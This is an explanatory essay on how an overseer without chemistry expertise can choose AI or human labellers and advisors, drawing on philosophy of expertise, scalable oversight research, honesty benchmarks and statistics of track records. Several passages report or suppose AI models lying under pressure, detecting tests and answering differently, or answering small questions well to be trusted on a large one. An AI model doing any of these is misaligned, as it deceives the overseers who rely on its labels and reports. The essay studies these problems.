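# Choosing AI advisors and labellers without the expertise to check them

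## What the overseer has to decide

People who build or use AI systems often depend on judgments in fields they do not know. A company that trains a language model to answer chemistry questions needs someone to mark the model's answers. A clinic manager with no medical training may have to decide which of two AI systems the clinic should consult about drug doses. Someone in this position does not know enough to choose by checking which candidate's answers are right. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper about laypeople who face rival specialists, Goldman (2001) called the human form of this the novice/expert problem.

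The overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI model that has to choose whom to rely on without having the relevant expertise. An advisor is a person or AI model whose answers the overseer may act on. A labeller is a person or AI model whose judgments of answers are used to train or evaluate another model. The study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working once models pass human level. Scalable oversight is still mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

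Suppose an overseer who knows no chemistry needs labels for 10,000 answers to chemistry questions. The overseer can choose from three AI models from different companies and five people who all describe themselves as chemists. The overseer can talk to the candidates, test them and compare them, but cannot tell a good answer about reaction mechanisms from a bad one. The chosen candidate's labels will be used to train a model that other people will ask about chemistry.

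### What the labels do

Most chat models are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes how it uses labels. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which gives a preference label. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula sets the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so a two-point lead corresponds to a preference about 88% of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

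No step requires anyone to check the answers against a chemistry reference. The scores come from the labellers' choices, and if the labellers regularly mark the wrong answer as the better one, the reward model will learn to score wrong answers higher. Even when a labeller picks the better answer, Lambert points out that it is often better only than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In mathematics, developers can often avoid this problem by using a program to compare the final answer with a known solution, but no such program exists for much of chemistry.

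The labeller is increasingly a language model prompted to act as a judge. In one version, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested in medicine and science, the judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each question, and lists that drew on reference answers were more accurate. This helps an overseer who can get good criteria, but it moves the need for expertise from marking answers to writing the criteria, because somebody has to know what a good answer to each chemistry question contains.

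The harm a bad labeller does depends on the pattern of its mistakes as well as their number. Suppose a labeller gets 8% of the 10,000 labels wrong. If those 800 errors are random, they mostly blur the signal, and more data can make up for some of it. If all 800 approve answers that ignore side products, the reward model learns to favour such answers, and training pushes the language model towards ignoring side products even in questions no labeller saw. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses how systematic distortions like this may persist through the reward model into later training, where optimisation can amplify flaws in the reward. Dismissing the labeller afterwards does not help much, because the overseer would still have to find the bad labels and train again.

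An AI labeller's own mistakes can also distort its grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Wrong answers counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake, and right answers were marked wrong when the judge had erred. This made models weaker than the judge look better than they were, and stronger ones look worse. Used as a labeller, such a judge would penalise the model being trained for becoming more accurate than the judge.

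With advice, unlike labelling, the overseer has one answer to consider and one decision to make. If the overseer asks one of the eight whether two waste solvents can go into the same drum, they can ask follow-up questions before acting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction between much oversight research, which is about producing training signals, and everyday use, where the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A single piece of bad advice may do more harm than a single bad label, but it is also more likely to be noticed, because people can see whether the drum heats up, while a bad label usually has no such visible result.

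### Choosing a source and checking an answer

The overseer could try to avoid choosing an advisor or labeller by checking every answer directly. Lambert explains that one of the intuitions behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for a short poem, but much less so for two proposed syntheses of the same compound, where a novice may not understand either. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that AI judges also have trouble checking answers. They tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer, and they miss whatever the references leave out when they rely on references alone.

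Bowman and colleagues discuss a medical version of the task, in which people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask in many different ways and accept only what the model repeats consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues add that this might not work in every case. A model that absorbed a debunked study may repeat its claims consistently too.

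Choosing a source appeals to an overseer who is short of time and knowledge because it replaces 10,000 judgments about chemistry with one judgment about a candidate. The overseer makes that judgment by inferring from some fact about the candidate, perhaps how it did on fifty questions or where it trained, that it will be reliable on thousands of other questions. Even when the inference is sound, a labeller who is right 95% of the time will supply 500 wrong labels, and the overseer won't know which ones they are. For a single piece of advice, the overseer can sometimes test the claim without judging its source. If a stranger says that vinegar will remove limescale from a kettle, the overseer can try it.

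Even the best of the eight candidates may not be good enough. Goldman similarly argues that someone who holds slightly fewer false beliefs than a badly misinformed public is not an expert, because expertise requires a substantial body of true beliefs as well as a lead over other people. The overseer therefore has to find out both which candidate is best and whether that candidate's labels would be worth training on. Evidence that ranks the candidates may not show how good they are. Sometimes the right choice is to leave the 10,000 answers unlabelled for now.

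### Competence and honesty

A candidate can fail the overseer by not knowing the answer or by not giving the answer it knows. Suppose one of the five people last studied chemistry in 1985 and sincerely reports what the textbook said then. This labeller is honest, but wrong wherever the field has since changed. Suppose also that one of the three models is competent but not honest, so it answers correctly when the overseer asks a neutral question but approves a false claim about a solvent when the prompt makes clear that the solvent's manufacturer wants it approved.

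Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made this distinction measurable. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone believe the statement. Since a model's beliefs can't be read directly, they took its belief to be the answer it gives under no pressure, provided it gives that answer consistently. They then asked the model about the same matter in a prompt that gave it a reason to state something false, for instance about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.

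Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues listed individually, lies made up between 27% and 63% of responses. These rates were measured under deliberate pressure, on models from early 2025 or before, so they don't estimate the share of false labels in a labelling job without that pressure. The results do undermine the hope that more knowledgeable models will also be more honest. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a later survey of how risks change with scale, lists the result unchanged. Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in honesty. On the same benchmark, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found gpt-oss-120b well ahead of the other models it compared, which fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that honesty depends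 on design decisions and fine-tuning.

A human advisor can be sincere and competent but still biased, which complicates the overseer's decision. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lying could explain some of that gap, but he notes that interests can also bias the judgment of people who sincerely believe what they write.

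The overseer observes only S. When a statement is false, the overseer cannot tell from it which of the two failings was the cause, though they need different remedies. Better reference material will improve an honest labeller but may only make a dishonest one harder to catch. Correct statements show that the candidate was able and willing to answer truthfully on those questions. Its ability probably carries over to similar questions, but its willingness carries over only if it has no more reason to mislead on the real job than it had on the test.

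### Ground truth and checkable questions

To test any candidate, the overseer needs ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the advisors under test. If the overseer instead lets the first model write the answer key and scores all eight candidates against it, that model will get full marks regardless of what it knows.

A checkable question is one whose answer the overseer can come to know without the expertise needed to produce it. For example, anyone can look up the boiling point of ethanol in a handbook or watch whether two clear solutions turn cloudy when mixed. Which mechanism a reaction follows is not checkable in this way, because the evidence is itself technical. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice does not understand from statements that a novice understands but cannot assess. "This compound causes cancer in rats" is of the second kind, which is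 probably more dangerous because the overseer may feel entitled to an opinion.

Looking up an answer in a handbook is weaker evidence than watching the outcome, because somebody had to trust the experts who compiled the handbook. That trust is usually harmless, but it did some harm in the case of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions for AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. The research company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology questions with the published literature and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, in The Decoder, reported that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and that nobody had required a full accuracy check. The benchmark's makers later ran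 their own check and put the figure at 18%, which is still high for an answer key. An overseer who had graded the eight candidates on those questions would have marked some of them down for correct answers.

Whether a question is checkable can also change with time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people had no way to determine for themselves whether this was true, so Goldman calls the statement esoteric for them. On the day itself, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to see the answer, and the statement will have become exoteric. Goldman builds his account of track records on that shift. The account suits some chemistry questions well, such as whether a new coating will survive two winters outdoors. But the answer would come too late for a labelling job, since the model will have finished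 training before the first winter is over.

### How AI candidates differ from human ones

The overseer can test the three models almost without limit, which gives them a great advantage over human candidates. Kim and colleagues used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions each, more questions than the whole chemistry job contains. A person spending five minutes on each question would need about 1,000 hours to take the same test. Human labelling is also expensive. Lambert puts one of the smaller contracts with a labelling company at roughly $500,000.

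A model can also run in as many copies as the job needs, so the same system that passed the test does the work, without getting tired. But every copy has the same blind spots. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. With 10,000 labels, the overseer can tolerate a fair amount of noise, but the reward model learns the bias.

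AI models change more between testing and use than people do between the interview and the job, because developers retrain models and replace them with new versions, sometimes under the same product name. Retraining can be useful, since a developer may be able to fix a weakness that the overseer has found. But the test results describe only the version tested, so an overseer who reuses them for a new version is relying on a model that nobody has examined.

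Three models don't necessarily give three independent opinions either, because different companies train on overlapping data, which leads their models to make similar mistakes. On one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested how well a panel of 32 AI judges could reproduce the spread of human opinion on whether one sentence supports another. By that measure, the panel was worth between two and four independent human labels. Chemists share textbooks and teachers, so the five people are not fully independent either, but the overseer can ask where each of them studied. It is harder to find out what training the models share, because companies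 seldom publish what their models trained on.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and answer differently from how it would in actual use. Human candidates nearly always know they are being interviewed, and interviewers allow for that, but an overseer may not be able to tell whether a model has detected the test.

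## The argument that it takes an expert to choose an expert

The overseer who needs 10,000 chemistry labels has eight candidates and knows no chemistry. According to an old argument, such an overseer can choose well only by luck. It has four premises:

1. To choose well, the overseer must be able to tell good advisors from bad ones.
2. To tell them apart, the overseer must judge their answers.
3. Judging answers in a field takes expertise in that field.
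4. The overseer does not have that expertise.

If all four premises are true, choosing a good source of chemical knowledge requires the overseer to already have the knowledge that the source was supposed to supply. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that laypeople sometimes choose well for good reasons has to reject at least one of them.

### From Plato's doctor to AI research

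An early version of this argument appears in Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC that W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1927. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", meaning a knowledge of what counts as knowledge, with no other subject matter. Socrates asks whether someone who had only this could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He reasons that the tester would have to check, in cases of health and disease, whether what the doctor says is true and what he does is right. This takes knowledge of medicine. He concludes that the tester would have to be a doctor too, and that in general people can recognise only those who practise their own craft.

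Socrates also describes what people would gain if he were wrong. They could find those who know and leave matters to them, and households and cities would run without error. His argument is strongest against the hope that good general judgment is enough to choose an expert, which is probably what most overseers rely on. It does not cover judging an expert by results, as a patient who knows no medicine can do by noticing that the fever has gone.

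The philosopher John Hardwig accepted much of the argument but still defended trusting experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. He concluded that it is sometimes rational for a layperson to refuse to think for themselves, because they are the weaker judge. In a 1991 paper, he called this kind of trust at least partially blind. Goldman objects that "blind" seems to mean that the layperson has no rational justification for the trust, even if it happens to lead to knowledge. Blind trust also doesn't help when two advisors contradict each other, because the overseer can't believe both.

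The programmer and essayist Paul Graham described the same circular problem in business in *Great Hackers* (2004). A company that wants beautiful products might try to hire a great designer, but a manager without taste won't recognise one. The manager can't judge a designer's portfolio, and Graham thinks awards depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. He calls this the design paradox, and he thinks people who can't program have a similar problem recognising good programmers. He advises anyone who wants to manage programmers without being one to give up. In *Hackers and Painters* (2003), he wrote that people's confidence in their eye for good design has no correlation with their actual ability, or perhaps a negative one. He gives no data for this, but if he is right, managers also can't tell from their own confidence whether they are able to judge design.

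Other parts of *Great Hackers* fit the argument less well. Graham says even good programmers can't recognise each other at a first meeting. He took Trevor Blackwell, whom he now considers a great programmer, for a complete idiot. In his experience, the only way to judge a programmer is to work with them on something, so expertise alone is not enough. He also says some fields are much easier to judge than programming, since anyone watching a hundred-metre race knows within ten seconds who is fastest.

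John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) quotes Graham's paradox and applies it to AI. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and some researchers hope to hand much of it to AI systems. Wentworth compares these researchers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Even an honest and competent expert can do little for a client who does not know which requests make sense.

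Wentworth says that for AI, the question is less whom to hire than which behaviour to train. Someone who can't tell expert reasoning from an imitation can't reliably reward the expert kind, so their mistakes end up in the training signal. He adds that the client often doesn't notice the failure, which rules out trial and error. In his example, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though the answer has nothing to do with how the plan would turn out. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

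### Answers that a novice can check

Judging an answer doesn't always take expertise in the field. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Even in the design paradox, the manager needs only enough taste to see that a car is ugly, not the ability to design a better one.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is generally pessimistic about what novices can judge, but he concedes in a footnote that deciding between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch. The person deciding can use whatever the experts agree about. Suppose two of the chemists disagree about whether a harmless mixture will give off gas, but agree that any gas would inflate a balloon stretched over the flask. The overseer can then settle their disagreement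 by watching the balloon.

The strongest exceptions are in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a proof in a formal language, tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether the author was brilliant, confused or lying, so the checker deals with both incompetence and dishonesty. The overseer still has to trust the checker, but the same program checks every theorem, and many people have had reason to look for faults in it.

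The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, has a human proof that runs to thousands of pages. If a team of AI agents wrote a formal version and it passed the proof checker Lean, a novice who could not follow a page of the original could accept the new proof without judging whether any of the agents was competent or honest.

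The novice would still need to know that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Suppose someone had accidentally defined "simple group" so strictly that no group fits the definition. The statement "every finite simple group is on this list" would then be true because there are no such groups, and the checker would accept a proof of it. Spotting the mistake takes some knowledge of group theory, but the expert has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, and can do so before anyone has written a proof. The overseer may therefore still have to choose an expert, but that expert would have much less to do.

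None of this helps much with the 10,000 chemistry answers. Which product a reaction gives depends on how molecules behave, and no set of axioms that a checker could use determines that in general. If the overseer had a formal proof about a model of the reaction, they still wouldn't know whether the model was right.

### Evidence about the advisor

The overseer may also be able to avoid judging the answers. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is without forming an opinion about who committed it. Goldman argues that a novice can similarly lack all of an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that this expert's reasons are better than a rival's. Hardwig's 1985 paper already allowed for reasons about other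 people's reasons, so the disagreement is mostly about whether novices can get such reasons.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts. The novice can consider the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's, and how many other apparent experts agree with each of them. The novice can also use appraisals by meta-experts, the people he or she relies on to judge who the experts are, and Goldman counts formal credentials among these appraisals. The fourth source is evidence of interests or biases that might distort each rival's judgment. The fifth is the rivals' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best source. He does not claim that the list is complete, or that a novice will always have evidence of any of these kinds.

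### Levy's reply

Levy agrees that people use these five kinds of evidence and often gain knowledge by doing so. But he denies that the evidence can give novices what Goldman wants it to, a basis for trusting one side that doesn't depend on already trusting the right people. He argues that novices would need the expertise they lack to use any of the five in that way.

Levy's main example is the public dispute over climate change. A well-prepared debater who works for an industry can sound better than a real climate scientist. Agreement among experts counts only if they are sufficiently independent of one another, but scientists properly rely on each other all the time, and the proper amount of reliance differs between fields. Each side accuses the other of financial motives, and both can point to people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, whom Levy describes as a willing ally of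 the campaigns to spread doubt, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

A novice who relies on meta-experts to identify the experts still has to choose the meta-experts. When people disagree about who the experts are, Levy expects them to disagree about the meta-experts too. He considers whether novices could instead rely on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. But journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the pooled effect is often too large. Researchers can estimate how many studies are missing, but determined dissenters will say that the published ones were accepted only because the field shuts out its critics. A novice can't easily assess that charge.

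He accepts that track records can help someone choose between two mechanics, but even then only up to a point. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic knows how to fit them, but the car may not have needed them. The customer could ask how often other mechanics recommend new pads, but their customers may drive differently. A fair comparison would require assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random.

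In harder cases even experts disagree about what happened. Levy's example is the recession of 2008. One study estimated that it led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But there is evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, so Levy asks how a novice could hope to judge the others. A dishonest side will also try to cast doubt on the record, as he says climate contrarians do when they claim that someone has manipulated the temperature data.

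Levy then compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who settles a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence personally. A typical example is a specialist in the evolution of viruses who rules on whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually unreliable, so knowing that a judgment came from trespassing is a reason to distrust it. Novices who use Goldman's list to settle a long-running dispute are doing much the same thing with less training, so Levy thinks they should distrust the result at least as much.

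On his account, the five kinds of evidence transfer trust from one source to another. People who trust the well-known universities come to trust the scientists who hold their degrees. Climate sceptics look at credentials and funding too, but they start by trusting different institutions, so checking more carefully would lead them to the same conclusions. They need better starting points, which the five kinds of evidence can't provide.

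### Where trust can start

The comparison with trespassing works only if choosing between two experts means settling their dispute. Goldman's example of the juror suggests that it sometimes doesn't, because testing a witness's eyesight is a different task from working out who committed the crime. Levy shows that choosing between experts does involve settling their dispute in many scientific controversies, but he doesn't show that it always does.

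His examples are also not typical of all disputes. He says that a dispute usually ends when the track records are easy to interpret, so the disputes that continue tend to be ones where novices can't interpret them. This explains well why track records haven't settled the climate debate, but it doesn't apply to the chemistry overseer. Perhaps nobody has ever compared these eight candidates, so there may be clear evidence about them that nobody has looked for. The overseer can also create new evidence by giving the candidates problems to solve, which someone listening to a public debate usually can't do.

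Some of that evidence can create trust where there was none. Suppose the overseer has twenty pairs of clear solutions, and each pair is equally likely to turn cloudy or stay clear when mixed. A candidate correctly predicts all twenty results before the overseer mixes them. The chance of guessing all twenty correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the overseer can check the results by eye, without trusting any university. Goldman argues that once novices have verified a few experts directly, they can reasonably extend some trust to people those experts trained or recommend. Direct verification supplies the starting point missing from Levy's account of how trust spreads.

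Levy's objection applies again when the overseer decides how far to extend the trust. Someone who can predict which solutions turn cloudy may not understand reaction mechanisms, and judging whether one skill carries over to the other takes some knowledge of chemistry. As in the brake pad example, the overseer has seen one kind of success and needs another. The objection also applies in full when the overseer starts from a bad source. If the answer key comes from a crank's website, testing will pick out the candidate who agrees with the crank, and more careful testing will pick out that candidate more reliably.

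Levy himself would rather improve the pool that novices choose from. He points out that when trade grew too large to rely on personal reputation, societies developed substitutes such as trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules, and he thinks expert advice now needs its own equivalents. This weakens the premise that the overseer must be able to tell good advisors from bad. A random pick from the eight candidates gives a good labeller 87.5% of the time if seven are good, but only 12.5% of the time if one is. But somebody who knows chemistry has to keep the bad candidates out, and Levy admits that whoever holds that power will be tempted to abuse it.

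### Overseers who know a little

Wentworth treats expertise as a matter of degree, whereas the argument assumes that the overseer either has it or lacks it. His own remedy is for the client to learn. He expects that a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better, except where a little knowledge makes the client overconfident. Better tools can help too. In his parable, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. But designing such a tool requires knowing which mistakes people will make, which also takes expertise.

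One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that non-experts work productively with experts all the time and that the sketch about the red lines is a parody. This is a fair objection to any claim that non-experts can't work well with experts. Patients find good surgeons, but licensing and hospitals usually help them, and an overseer choosing among new AI models may have no comparable help.

Another commenter argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because if that were mostly false, someone who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince others, and good ideas would have no advantage in open debate. The commenter thought that developers might train an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but that the explanations might be good on the training questions and misleading in real alignment research, where the overseer has no reliable test.

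Another objection is that Wentworth's argument gives no reason to prefer human research, because people who can't recognise a good idea about alignment when an AI system proposes it will presumably have trouble recognising one of their own. People learn about a problem as they work on it, which may partly answer this objection. Another commenter suggested that those who want to hand alignment research to AI usually haven't tried very hard to understand the problem themselves.

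One researcher in the discussion wanted people to work on alignment now, partly so that they would be in a better position to automate it later. The researcher argued that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability, but acknowledged that the plan could fail if future work needed such different skills that today's best people could no longer assess it.

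## Track records judged by later outcomes

Goldman himself raises the objection to track records that checking an advisor's past answers seems to take the same knowledge the overseer lacks. If novices could tell which of an expert's past answers were right, it is hard to see why they needed an expert to answer those questions.

His solution depends on time passing, as in his example of the eclipse in Santa Fe. Similarly, few people know how to fix an air conditioner, but anyone can feel whether it blows cold air after the repair. Someone who keeps getting such answers right presumably has knowledge or a method that other people lack, and a novice can conclude this without learning what the method is. For these questions, the premise that judging answers takes expertise in the field is false, because the overseer judges them after the outcome has become plain to a novice.

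Goldman argues that even a few successes are unlikely to be luck when a question has a great many possible answers, as many questions do. For example, a doctor chooses one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first tried to land a spaceship on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that didn't.

This is less convincing for the doctor than for the engineers, because patients often recover after the wrong treatment too. If 60% of people with an ailment recover within a week whatever they take, a doctor who prescribes sugar pills will have a 60% success rate. Goldman allows for this in a brief parenthesis, saying that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. Records of chemical advice need a similar comparison. If 90% of the reactions in a set work as planned, an advisor who approves every plan will be right 90% of the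 time without knowing any chemistry.

Goldman admits that his account gives novices no algorithm for settling every dispute. In most disputes, the novice can't find out how often each expert has been right. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research it. People who oversee AI systems are in a better position, because they can start keeping records themselves. Forecasting competitions already do this on a large scale. The organisers collect predictions about world events and score them once the outcomes are known, so nobody has to judge the reasoning. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on August 20 a bot was leading one such competition, the summer Metaculus Cup, with 661 points, 40 more than the best human. AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best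 human forecasters.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose one labeller is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and the overseer wants to find out which is better from their records. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good labellers, and to want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. If the two labellers have accuracies p and q, the number of questions that each has to answer is roughly

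n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that go with 5% and 80%. For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, n is about 290. The gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Telling a 90% labeller from a 60% one takes about 29 questions each, but telling 95% from 90% takes about 430, even though the weaker labeller would put twice as many errors into the 10,000 chemistry labels.

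The overseer needs fewer questions if both labellers answer the same ones, because hard questions then count against both. Suppose the stronger labeller is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 70%. If both are right on 65% of the questions, only the stronger one on 15%, and only the weaker one on 5%, about 150 questions are enough to tell them apart. An overseer who has to pick one of them may accept weaker evidence. If each labeller answers a different set of 50 questions, the stronger one will come out ahead about 88% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

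Luck is more of a problem when an overseer chooses the best of many candidates. If eight candidates were each right 75% of the time and answered 50 questions, the top scorer would get about 83% on average. An overseer who expected that accuracy from the winner's later labels would get about 75% instead. Testing the winner alone on a second set of questions would give a fair estimate.

The overseer also needs to know whether the best candidate is good enough. If a candidate's true error rate is e, its chance of answering n questions without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when e is close to 3/n, so if the candidate makes no mistakes, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than about 3/n. A candidate that correctly predicts whether twenty pairs of solutions will turn cloudy is almost certainly not guessing. But the same record is compatible with an error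 rate of nearly 14%, which would mean up to 1,400 wrong labels in 10,000. The candidate would need 300 correct answers in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

All these figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same type of reaction, a candidate who misunderstands that type will probably miss several at once. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 290 questions provide only as much information as about 78 independent ones. An overseer who knows no chemistry may not notice that the questions form groups.

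### Weighting advisors instead of choosing one

An overseer can sometimes combine the advice of several advisors instead of choosing one. Herrmann's *Prediction with expert advice* (2022) applies a family of machine learning methods to Goldman's problem of the novice and the rival experts, in which the novice listens to every expert and gives more weight to those who have done better so far. Herrmann describes this as answering the question by changing it, because the novice forms their own judgment and never has to decide whom to believe.

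The method works in rounds. Each advisor gives a prediction, such as a 70% chance that a reaction will work. The overseer combines these into one prediction, then sees what happened, and everyone receives a loss between 0 and 1. With the simplest measure, an advisor who said 70% loses 0.3 if the reaction works and 0.7 if it fails. In one standard version, an advisor whose losses so far add up to L has the weight

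w = e^(−ηL)

and the overseer's next prediction is the average of the advisors' predictions using these weights. All advisors start with equal weight. The positive number η sets how harshly the method punishes losses. If η is 0.136, an advisor who has lost ten units more than a rival has about a quarter of the rival's weight, and one who has lost thirty more has less than 2% of it.

The overseer's "regret" is the loss it has suffered beyond that of the best single advisor, whom nobody could have identified at the start. With N advisors and T rounds, the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start who is best, and it shrinks if the overseer punishes losses harshly. The second is the cost of overreacting to bad luck, and it grows. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal, and the total is then

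√((T/2) ln N)

Herrmann gives only the rate at which this falls per round and cites Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook for the details. For ten advisors and 1,000 questions, η is 0.136 and each term is about 17, so the overseer loses at most 34 units more than the best advisor, or 0.034 per question. A thousand advisors would raise the limit only to 59. With ten advisors and 100 questions, the limit is about 0.11 per question, which could easily be larger than the difference between a good advisor and a mediocre one.

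The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes and advice, even if some advisors lie or work together. But an advisor can still do great harm by answering small questions well in order to be believed on a large one, because the method counts the loss on any question as at most one unit. The guarantee is also only relative to the best advisor, so the overseer can still do badly if every advisor is poor. If the best of the ten loses 100 units in 1,000 rounds, the overseer loses at most 134, but if the best loses 400, the overseer may lose 434.

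According to Herrmann, the method applies only if the novice gets the advisors' predictions in advance, the questions form a sequence, and the novice can observe the outcomes. There are versions for novices who see only some of the outcomes, but their guarantees are somewhat weaker. Even simple questions need careful wording. For example, if the question is which team will win a match, someone has to decide how to score the predictions if it is cancelled.

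Acting on the advice can also hide the outcome. If an advisor warns a clinic that a drug will harm certain patients and the clinic stops using it, the clinic will never find out whether the warning was right. By contrast, a city that moves money from hurricane preparation to help for people with heatstroke doesn't change the chance of a hurricane, so it can score the forecasts as usual. For cases like the clinic's, Herrmann suggests asking each expert for two predictions, one for each decision the novice might make, and treating the outcome of the rejected decision as missing. He leaves open how well this would work.

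The method is a poor fit for the 10,000 chemistry labels. Nobody reports whether each label was correct, so the weights would barely change. The method suits repeated advice much better, such as when a laboratory asks eight models every morning which of the day's reactions will work and sees the results by evening.

### What people do with a record

Most people who take advice from AI systems form an impression of them over several conversations rather than calculating weights. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well such impressions follow an assistant's accuracy.

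Participants began by answering 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth if the Earth were shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered each one again afterwards.

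The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always defended the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched in the fifth conversation.

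| Experiment | Advisor | Correct answers shown | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, ended on a question the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It ended on the question each participant had been most confident about and got right, so the assistant always defended a wrong answer.

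People followed the helpful assistant much more often than the unhelpful one when they saw the correct answers, but the assistant's record made no reliable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people to abandon a correct answer they had been very sure of. The figure for the helpful assistant was 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

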